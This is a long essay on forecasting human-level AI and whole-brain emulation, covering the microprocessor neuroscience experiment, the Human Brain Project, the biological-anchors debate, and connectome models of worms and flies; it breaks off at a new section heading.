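Kurzweil expected better tools for studying the brain to lead to an understanding of it. This is hard to test on brains because nobody knows the right answers to check a method's results against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard neuroscience methods on a computer chip instead.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which is almost identical to the one in an early Atari games console. Another team had already removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped its transistors, the switches that make up a chip. That team's simulator tracks every wire and can run games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

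Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. A method that worked would bring researchers closer to that explanation.

Neuroscientists often study damage to find out what a part of the brain does. Jonas and Kording damaged the simulated chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of about as many others made no difference. Another 186 each mattered to only one game. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, which aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to conclude that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

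Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity changes with some feature of the world. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. In a brain, these might have looked like brightness detectors, but Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors had no direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that the pattern came from differences between stages of the game.

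To study connectivity, they used an algorithm that sorts components into types according to their wiring. In the part of the chip with three of the registers, it separated transistors that store information from those that mostly invert signals and those that connect the registers to a shared line. These groups reflect real differences in how the circuit uses its transistors, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how it computes.

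Other methods had similar results:

| Method | What it picked up | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that looked much like brain signals | The rhythms were side effects of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed influence in the other direction and found a false link between two parts of the decoder |
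| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six signals | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | It gave little insight into how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording concluded that even unlimited data is not enough for understanding. They had a perfect recording of every transistor in the chip they studied, so they couldn't have learned more about it with better recording equipment. This is a problem for anyone who forecasts neuroscience from trends in such equipment.

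Jonas and Kording themselves raise the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor. Neurons are slower than transistors, have far more inputs, work in parallel and behave partly at random. They evolved over millions of years, while a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording reply that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It is small and predictable, it has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and experimenters can change any part of it.

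That answers only part of the objection. A processor can run any program, and the instructions for Donkey Kong are stored outside it, so damaging the processor could never reveal a part devoted to the game. Brain regions are more specialised, which might make lesions and tuning curves more informative. Jonas and Kording concede this for tuning curves but warn that the specialisation may be partly an illusion, since neurons within one region often respond very differently from one another.

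The experiment is better evidence against a set of methods than against the possibility of understanding brains. Jonas and Kording used methods that graduate students learn, and tried them only on the first ten seconds of each game. They expected better results from experiments that isolate a single computation, and from better theories. Someone who knew that processors contain adding circuits could look for one. Nobody knows when neuroscience will have equivalent theories, and their timing was also the hardest thing to estimate in Sandberg's model.

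### The Human Brain Project

One prominent forecast of a complete brain model has already passed its deadline. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, claimed that people could build a model of the human brain within about ten years. He was leading the Blue Brain Project, which made detailed simulations of small pieces of rodent brain. In 2015 his group published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain.

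By then Markram had founded a much larger programme, the Human Brain Project, which started in October 2013 with a promise of €1 billion. He said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, reprinted from Nature. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* also gives the goal as a simulation of the entire brain by 2023.

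The grant proposal was worded more carefully. It promised computing infrastructure for brain research that would help "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", and that passage gave no deadline. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the passage as the project's founding aim.

The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention, and a network of 18 laboratories left. That July, more than 150 scientists, and later several hundred, signed an open letter to the European Commission, which funded the project. They said managers were running the project badly and its science had partly gone off course. Markram later said some neuroscientists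 had not been ready to unite behind a single vision.

A mediation committee told the project to restore the cognitive research, focus on fewer activities and choose concrete objectives it could achieve in the time available. It also asked the project to describe its mission "clearly and faithfully". In February 2015 the board replaced the three-person executive committee with a larger one, and in the following years the project focused increasingly on tools for other researchers.

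By the time it ended in September 2023, the Human Brain Project had received €607 million and involved about 500 scientists. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million. Pipa and colleagues describe all €607 million as EU funding, but the project's closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partners' contributions in the total.

The money produced more than 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, but not a simulated human brain. It also paid for work on two computer systems with brain-like circuits, and for EBRAINS, an online platform that offers researchers about 160 tools. In a trial with 356 epilepsy patients, researchers tested whether models based on individual brain scans could help surgeons find where seizures begin. These models represent brain regions and the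 connections between them, so they are much less detailed than what Markram promised.

Pipa and colleagues, a panel of five experts who reviewed the project for the European Commission, called its results impressive. They praised EBRAINS and the epilepsy work but found the research on brain-inspired AI fragmented and saw no successful overall strategy for the robotics. In their conclusions, they describe understanding the brain as a formidable challenge in both 2013 and 2024 but don't mention the missing simulation. The panel members had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and the interviews they list were with people inside it, which is reason to discount their praise somewhat.

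Several scientists were harsher in Scientific American. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project. John Ngai, who runs a large American brain initiative, was more sympathetic, and defended collecting data when the steps towards a major goal are unclear.

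Markram's forecast failed. The project fell short of what he promised, but thousands of researchers use what it built. Neither result settles whether people can emulate a brain. The project never scanned a whole human brain at the resolution that the 2008 roadmap called for. Markram tried to assemble a typical brain from general data about cells and connections, whereas the roadmap proposed copying a particular brain. Quarrels, changes of leadership and a shifting agenda would also have hurt the work even if the brain were simple.

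Computing speed was also an obstacle. Pipa and colleagues report that supercomputers typically needed several minutes to simulate one second of cell-level activity in large networks, so researchers couldn't use them to study learning that takes hours or days.

Allen and Greaves would have expected Markram to miss his deadline, and so would Sandberg, who thought emulation was feasible but very unlikely before 2040. The missed deadline therefore doesn't show which side is right. It does count against the idea that a large budget can produce the neuroscience on time, an idea that Sandberg and Bostrom had already doubted.

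Many neuroscientists were sceptical of Markram's date from the start. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If funders favour the boldest proposals, the best-known dates will tend to be too early, even if most neuroscientists are cautious.

### How much an emulation requires people to understand

Supporters of emulation have a different answer to the complexity brake. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. If so, the brake slows neuroscientists but need not delay a copied brain. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts Allen and Greaves's argument against copying, which is that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight.

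The microchip supports Cannon up to a point. Its simulator runs Donkey Kong from a map of the wiring and a rule for how transistors behave. It needs no information about what an adding circuit is or how the game works, and it would run just as well if every attempt to explain the chip had failed. Jonas and Kording call the wiring map the first crucial step towards the simulation.

But this works because engineers already understand the basic parts, which is the reason Byrnes gave when he discussed copying software. Jonas and Kording knew of no technique for recovering each neuron's response along with its wiring. The scan of the chip was also incomplete, because the photographs missed one layer. The team inferred another 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total, from the arrangement of the rest, which they could do because engineers know how such circuits work. A copy of only what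 the microscope showed probably wouldn't have run.

People also need some understanding of the brain to decide what an emulation can leave out, as Sandberg and Bostrom accepted. Engineers design chips with scale separation, so that a model of their larger-scale behavior can ignore the finer details, but no designer ensured that brains work this way. Jonas and Kording mention, for example, that a neuron's branches may do some computing of their own, which a model limited to spikes and synapses would omit.

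Trial and error can help, but only if the tests are demanding enough. On the chip, any one of nearly half the transistors could fail and all three games would still draw their first picture. A researcher who tested no further might decide that these transistors didn't matter and discover the mistake later in the game. Similarly, an emulated brain might sleep and wake convincingly but lack something it needs to learn a language.

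To emulate a brain, people therefore need to understand its components and know which of their properties matter, but they don't need to know what every circuit is for. This is a smaller job than understanding "every facet" of the brain, but the complexity brake could still slow it. Jonas and Kording estimate that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, with a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse. If a few rules cover most of this variety, the job may be manageable, but if every type needs its own rules and closer study keeps revealing more types, emulation will face the same brake as any other attempt to understand the brain.

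## The view that AI does not need the brain

The complexity brake delays AI only if building AI requires understanding the brain. AI companies have mostly tried to create the software from scratch instead.

### Birds and aircraft

People who hold this view often point out that nobody built an aircraft by copying a bird. The AI researchers Hayes and Ford develop this comparison in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They think imitation made sense at first, because birds were the only model and nobody knew which of their features mattered for flight. Inventors fixed beaks to flying machines, and around 1900 somebody patented a flying suit with feathered wings.

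In their account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and divided flight into separate problems. The Wright brothers worked on lift, engine power and the control of each kind of turn one at a time, using box kites and launch catapults. Theory also came from work on machines. Nobody got the idea of an airfoil, the shape that produces lift, by looking at real wings, because they are too complicated and flexible. Experimenters found it with artificial wings and could then see that a gull's wing was also an airfoil.

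The Wrights did learn from birds, though. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1900), Wright reported that buzzards tipped by a gust seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers later steered their own aircraft by twisting its wings. A forum essay, *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, uses this history to argue against the view that AI does not need the brain. It compares hand-written programs to blimps, which fly without wings, and neural networks to aeroplanes, whose designers kept the wing but left out the feathers.

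The history of flight is good evidence that engineers don't need to copy an animal, but it does little to show that studying one is useless. Hayes and Ford accept that aircraft designers still look to birds for ideas.

The comparison with flight also depends on what counts as success. Hayes and Ford doubt that an aeroplane will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea, and they conclude that AI researchers should stop trying to reproduce human abilities. But a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work is more like an aircraft that can do everything a bird does in the air. Aircraft show that engineers can match part of a natural ability by other means, and far exceed it in some respects, but nobody has yet built one that can do everything a flying bird can.

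### Engines and brains

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo answers arguments like the complexity brake with a thought experiment in which human-level AI needs only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain. Brains would still be complicated. A brain that big would use ten times as much energy and make birth harder, so evolution would favour designs that do more with fewer neurons. Predators would eat animals whose childhoods were ten times as long, so evolution would also build in instincts. Kokotajlo concludes that because brains would look complicated whether or not AI was easy to build, their complexity is almost no evidence that it is hard.

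This argument is convincing about complexity in general. It doesn't refute an objection based on a particular ability that engineers have tried and failed to reproduce, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that it does. He asks sceptics to show both that AI needs the ability and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training.

He also guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines determined the date of powered flight, and a research assistant collected figures for historical engines. The Wrights' engine had roughly the same ratio as bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade. With engines a hundred times more powerful, somebody could have flown a crude frame with a rotor on each tip.

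Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence about AI, and it is only one case. The comparison might also work better for flight than for AI, because birds and aeroplanes have to support their weight in the same air. Bird muscle is therefore a rough guide to the engine an aeroplane needs. Nobody knows of a similar law for how much computing it takes to think.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people should stop using brains to estimate how much computing AI needs. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes his case through imaginary arguments with earlier forecasters. He says the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing AI would take given that knowledge. If *c*(*t*) is the computing available in year *t*, *k*(*t*) is what people know by then, and *q* is the computing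 required at a given level of knowledge, AI becomes possible in the first year when

*c*(*t*) ≥ *q*(*k*(*t*))

Forecasters can plot *c*, but they have no graph of *k* and know almost nothing about *q*. They can expect the computing required to fall as people learn more and the computing available to rise, so at some point the computing available should meet the requirement, but they can't tell when.

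Forecasters use brain comparisons to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs. In the dialogue, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates from the retina that a brain does about 10^13 operations per second, and predicts human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers should be that fast by then. Yudkowsky replies that a brain also uses about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive as soon as people can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argues that brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he expects the same is true of computation.

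*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* gives some reasons to expect AI to differ from the brain. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often isn't possible. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that someone with enough knowledge could build a mind as capable as a human one with less computing than a brain uses. He also rejects the idea that AI might have to simulate the brain down to its neurotransmitters. Copying a particular person might take that much detail, but he finds it wildly implausible that intelligence depends on all of it.

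Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misrepresented Moravec. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano quoted Moravec's prediction that a humanlike computer would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would affect the world sometime between those years, with wide error bars. His reading weakens the example of a failed forecast but doesn't affect the 20-watt argument.

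Yudkowsky mainly criticized Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, from which Byrnes took his lifetime anchor. Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computing. *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

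Cotra allowed for new ideas by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that new ideas often replace a method instead of steadily reducing the computing it needs. If her assumption held for the past, he argued, people using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match the AI of 2021 with about fifty times as much computing as it used. In 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. He expected that if AI arrived around 2040, its builders would reach it "via some route that you don't know how to take".

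### What this means for a list of prerequisites

The 20-watt argument applies only to forecasts that treat the brain's use of some resource as a target for a different kind of machine. It is an objection to using Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates to predict when engineered AI will arrive, but not to the estimates themselves, which are of the computing needed to run a model of a brain. Byrnes's estimate is a less clear case, because his machine would use the brain's methods, but he expects programmers to find shortcuts that brains can't use.

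Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is a problem for prerequisite lists too. Every route's list includes some discovery whose date nobody knows how to predict. His formula also implies that the items don't have separate dates. Eth's requirements for engineered AI were hardware and AI research, and a forecaster who takes the later of the two dates assumes that each is ready in some particular year. But a forecaster can't say when the hardware will be ready without also saying what people will know by then. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI would take 10^32 operations with the knowledge of 2030 and 10^27 with the knowledge of 2040. The same computers could be far too slow in 2030 and more than fast enough in 2040.

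The forecaster's list also leaves out routes that are still unknown, which is why Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did. But if the route on the list fails and nobody finds another, AI will come later than the list implies. Yudkowsky accepts that the timing is very hard to predict and doesn't offer a better calculation.

### How the forecast based on computing turned out

Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, defended forecasts based on computing power in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress, partly because researchers develop algorithms to suit the machines they have.

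Christiano's figures for chess partly support Shulman. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing power to far less than a thousandth. But software looks much more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs gain little from extra computing power. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that any algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a limit, and that new algorithms matter mostly because they raise that limit.

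Since 2020, Cotra's method has held up better than her date. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), most of the improvement in AI has come from more computing, as she expected, and no new approach has replaced the one she assumed. The biggest surprise was that models became better at long tasks around 2024, when developers found ways to let them use more computing while answering. The essay doesn't count this as the sort of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

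Cotra's median now looks too late, mainly because she seems to have underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, largely on the basis of a single study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, measured the improvement at about 200% a year. Combined with growth in computing, this made AI training 10.7 times more effective each year, when Cotra's approach implied about 3.6. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take nearly 22 years at Cotra's rate, but less than 12 at the rate based on Epoch's measurements.

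Yudkowsky was right that a forecast could go badly wrong because nobody knew how quickly knowledge would advance. He may also have been right to expect AI sooner, though it is too early to say, because nobody has built human-level AI. He was less right to doubt that anyone could measure progress in algorithms and extrapolate it.

### What engineered AI has done

Companies have made this progress by training artificial neural networks on text, code, images, and feedback from people or automatic tests. This training doesn't require scanning or emulating a brain.

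METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything beyond 16 hours. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was about four minutes.

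Engineered AI had already done well in mathematics and on unfamiliar puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Newer systems have gone further.

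None of this proves that engineered AI will reach human level. A model that completes a long task only half the time is unreliable, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where results are easy to check. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* warns that METR's measurements don't translate perfectly to real life. But people have now reproduced a great deal of human reasoning with very little of the neuroscience that the other routes require, so anyone who still thinks the brain is necessary has to name an ability that these methods can't reach.

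### The brain has helped

Engineers did take ideas from the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that could carry out logical operations. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. Today's networks are much larger and more complicated, but they still learn by adjusting connections between simple units.

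The design of convolutional networks is based partly on experiments on cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a line in one place, and others that respond to the same line across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980. Yann LeCun later trained a network with a related design to read handwritten postcodes.

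Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew partly out of research on how animals learn. Neuroscience has also drawn on ideas from AI. In the 1990s researchers noticed that some neurons that release dopamine seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, a quantity AI researchers were already using to train programs.

*brains planes blimps and algorithms* favours comparing neural networks to brains but accepts that backpropagation, the method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, probably doesn't happen in brains. Several other standard components of these networks have no known biological equivalent. Researchers have tried more realistic neurons and learning rules, but these usually worked less well than increasing the number of simple neurons.

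It's hard to know whether engineers would have thought of neural networks without neuroscience, but the answer matters little for a forecast. Even if McCulloch and Pitts's work was essential, it was finished in 1943, so it can't delay AI now. Neuroscience can delay AI only if AI needs a discovery that nobody has made yet.

### The brain would help

People learn from far less data than AI models do. By common estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because children also learn from seeing and touching things, start with abilities that evolved, and learn far fewer subjects. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that brains use better learning methods.

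Kokotajlo sketches how someone could turn this into a serious argument that AI is far off:

1. The most important jobs, such as running a company or designing a new chip, don't come with millions of examples to learn from. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had acquired them.
2. Researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people and haven't succeeded.
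3. Networks need less data as they grow, but even much larger ones would still need more than people do.
4. Searching for a better design by trial and error could take far too much computing, because evolution needed a huge number of generations.

He made these claims up as an example of what a good argument would need, and suspected that some were false. He says someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need to match a bird's energy efficiency and its control in the air. Aircraft turned out not to need that efficiency, and engineers soon worked out how to control them.

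Several researchers think that language models lack something important. LeCun has long argued that predicting text doesn't give a machine the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. But he proposes a different kind of artificial network as the solution, so he could be right about language models even if AI needs no new neuroscience. Byrnes expects the missing piece to be the brain's learning algorithm. Supporters of "NeuroAI", such as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, want AI researchers to study how animals move, perceive and cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Adam Marblestone, another neuroscientist, has emphasised the brain's built-in training signals.

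Neuroscience is worth funding because we know from the brain that efficient learning is possible, and discovering how it works might save AI developers years of trial and error. But this doesn't show that the brain's solution is the only one. Engineers may not even need an efficient solution if they can make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing.

### Forecasts for AI and for emulation

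*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* places the current debate over when human-level AI will arrive between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Several of the forecasts behind that range are closely related. In 2023 Tom Davidson revised Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. John Crox later put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. The two forecasts share a model of how AI develops but assume different growth rates.

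A survey that AI Impacts ran in late 2023 gave later dates, which depended heavily on the definition used. About 2,800 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The survey predates most of the progress on long tasks.

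| Forecast | What it dates | Median or range | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crox, with Epoch's figures | Human-level AI | 2030 | Davidson's model is otherwise right |
| Davidson (2023) | Human-level AI | 2043 | AI speeds up AI research as the model assumes |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Cotra (2020) | Transformative AI | 2052 | Biology is a fair guide to the computing required |
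| Byrnes (2026) | Brain-like superintelligence | 5 to 25 years away | Somebody works out the brain's main learning methods |
| Sandberg (2014) | Emulation of a human brain | 2064 | Emulation is possible and computers become powerful enough |

The fast forecasts put human-level AI decades before emulation. The slow ones overlap with Sandberg's range, and the survey's date for automating every occupation is later than his median. Emulation could therefore come first, but only if engineered AI arrives much later than the fast forecasts predict and emulation avoids the delays that Sandberg's model leaves out. Sandberg also does not account for any help that neuroscientists might get from human-level AI.

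### What would show that the brain is required

Building one human-level machine without further neuroscience would disprove the claim that AI requires the brain. The failure of other methods can't prove the claim, because someone may always try another one. Until such a machine is built, evidence can make the claim more or less believable.

Koene (2024) suggests one way it might become more believable. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected the effective computing used for AI, which includes gains from better algorithms, to grow more than ten-billion-fold during the 2020s. Growth would then slow sharply, because companies could hardly spend more than $100 billion to $1 trillion on a computing cluster and would already have made the easiest improvements to their chips. If AI hadn't reached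 human level by then, it might take much longer.

In that case, Koene argues, progress would depend on new ideas that "may very well have to come from the human brain". He thinks the answer might lie in how different brain regions work together, which researchers could miss by studying one region at a time. He therefore recommends working on emulation now as a hedge.

A hedge can be worthwhile even if people will probably never need it, so Koene doesn't have to show that AI needs the brain. A slowdown in AI progress wouldn't show that, because AI would stall if companies ran out of money for bigger computers, whether the missing ideas were in the brain or in mathematics.

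A stall would be more informative if it lasted for years while computing and research continued to grow. Researchers would agree on an ability that their systems lacked, and many groups would fail to produce it with methods not taken from the brain. Then someone would discover how the brain produces it, and systems using that discovery would succeed where similar systems without it still failed. Engineers might eventually have found the same method themselves, but a forecaster would have good reason to treat neuroscience as the bottleneck.

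The last long stall in neural networks ended in 2012 with AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on a very large collection of photographs using fast graphics chips. The basic design had been developed decades earlier, based partly on the visual cortex. Since then, the amount of data and computing power had changed the most.

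## Is a wiring diagram enough to reproduce what a brain does?

A forecast for emulation depends on whether researchers must measure more than the connectome, the brain's wiring diagram, before they can build the model. If the connectome were enough, they would need only that and a big enough computer, and Sandberg's guess about how long the neuroscience will take would matter much less. Researchers can test whether it is enough on the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, because they already have connectomes for both.

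### Forty years with the worm's connectome

In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and his colleagues published a map of the worm's 302 neurons (300 in some recent counts). Zanichelli and colleagues recount that the team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was inadequate, so the team traced the neurons through printed images with coloured pens. The team found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which let electric current pass directly from one cell to another.

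Nobody has turned this map into an emulation that neuroscientists accept. A lack of computing power isn't the reason, since an ordinary computer can easily run a model of 300 neurons.

The map has some faults. White's team pieced it together from five animals, and later maps suggest that 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. But even a perfect map of one worm wouldn't give a modeller enough information. If it shows ten synapses from one neuron to another, the modeller still needs to know whether they excite or inhibit the second neuron, how strongly they act, and how that neuron responds. The static map doesn't contain those responses, as *Low-dimensional functionality of complex network dynamics* (2013) points out.

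Measuring a worm neuron's electrical properties directly is slow, because researchers have to cut through the animal's tough outer layer and attach a fine electrode, and they can do this for only a few cells at a time. Worm neurons also communicate through more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells not connected to the sender by a synapse. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included these signals.

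OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal anyway, from ion channels to muscles. Its modellers had recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated the rest from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but it doesn't learn, and it can't yet react to what it touches or smells because signals pass only from its nervous system to its body.

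BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, links 136 simulated neurons, a body with 96 muscles and surroundings it can sense in a closed loop. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrode recordings and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of living worms. This is good evidence that the parts can work together, but the model has fewer than half the worm's neurons and only one behaviour. Its synapses also depend as much on this fitting as on the wiring diagram.

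### What happened when researchers stimulated the worm's neurons

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring map more directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In 113 immobilised worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, with the sign of each synapse estimated from the genes the cells express.

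The map had some predictive value. Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses tended to respond more, and directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other. But many directly connected pairs showed no reliable response, while some pairs responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost nothing. Over all pairs, the predictions had an *R*² below zero, which means that guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

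Randi and colleagues next fitted the signs and strengths of the existing connections to their measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way, which suggests that signals outside the synapses cause part of the mismatch. One of the worm's neurons has the machinery to inhibit its partner through a synapse but excites it through a neuropeptide.

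The mutants still didn't match the map well, so neuropeptides can't be the whole explanation. The simulation's assumptions about how neurons behave may be wrong, and the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial to the next. The experiment is therefore evidence against combining the wiring with standard assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a better model based on the same wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, models a small set of neurons involved in crawling and stimulates them one at a time for comparison with Randi's results.

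Other researchers have tried using recordings without the wiring. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the networks could predict that activity about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from 8,400 worms.

### A fly model with one adjustable number

Researchers have had more success predicting behaviour from wiring in the fly, although its brain is far larger. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled about 127,400 neurons using a connectome of the fly's brain. Their neurons are "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose the charge, and fire if it gets high enough. If *v* is a neuron's voltage above its resting level in millivolts, *g* is its current input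 and *t* is time in milliseconds, then

*dv*/*dt* = (*g* − *v*) ÷ 20,  *dg*/*dt* = −*g* ÷ 5

When *v* reaches 7, the neuron fires and *v* returns to zero. Each spike from another neuron changes *g* by 0.275 for every synapse between the two, raising it if the sender is excitatory and lowering it if the sender is inhibitory. Software had predicted whether each sender was excitatory or inhibitory from images of the synapses. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 themselves. They took the other numbers from earlier studies, and they didn't train the model to do anything.

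To simulate a taste of sugar, the researchers made the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's particular wiring.

They compared the model's predictions with living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off:

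| Question | Model's prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Do ten cell types already linked to feeding respond to sugar? | All ten do | All ten do |
| Does activating each of those ten extend the proboscis? | Eight do | All ten do |
| Which of 106 cell types extend the proboscis when activated? | 11 do | 10 of the 11 do, and so do 4 of the other 95 |
| Does silencing six chosen neurons reduce the response to water? | All six do | Five do |
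| Do two groups of touch neurons in the antenna both strongly activate a grooming neuron? | Only one does | Only one does |

The grooming result is impressive because both groups synapse directly onto the grooming neuron, so someone who checked only for direct connections would have expected both to activate it. In the model, three other neurons seem to block one group's signal. The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, which researchers had thought signaled attractive tastes, would discourage feeding, and an experiment confirmed this.

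Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were right. This slightly overstates the model's predictive ability. Most of the 106 cell types tested for an effect on the proboscis had none, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87% on that test, compared with the model's 95%. The model got 84% of the remaining predictions right.

The predictions are also mostly about whether a neuron takes part in a reflex. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the firing rates to be accurate. Every neuron in their model is silent until something excites it, so activating an inhibitory neuron alone has no effect. That probably explains why the model was wrong about Phantom, a cell type that seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model was also wrong about Usnea, which appears to use neuropeptides. Even the strongest simulated taste of sugar activated only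 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total, so these tests provide little evidence about the rest of the brain.

### Adding a task to the wiring

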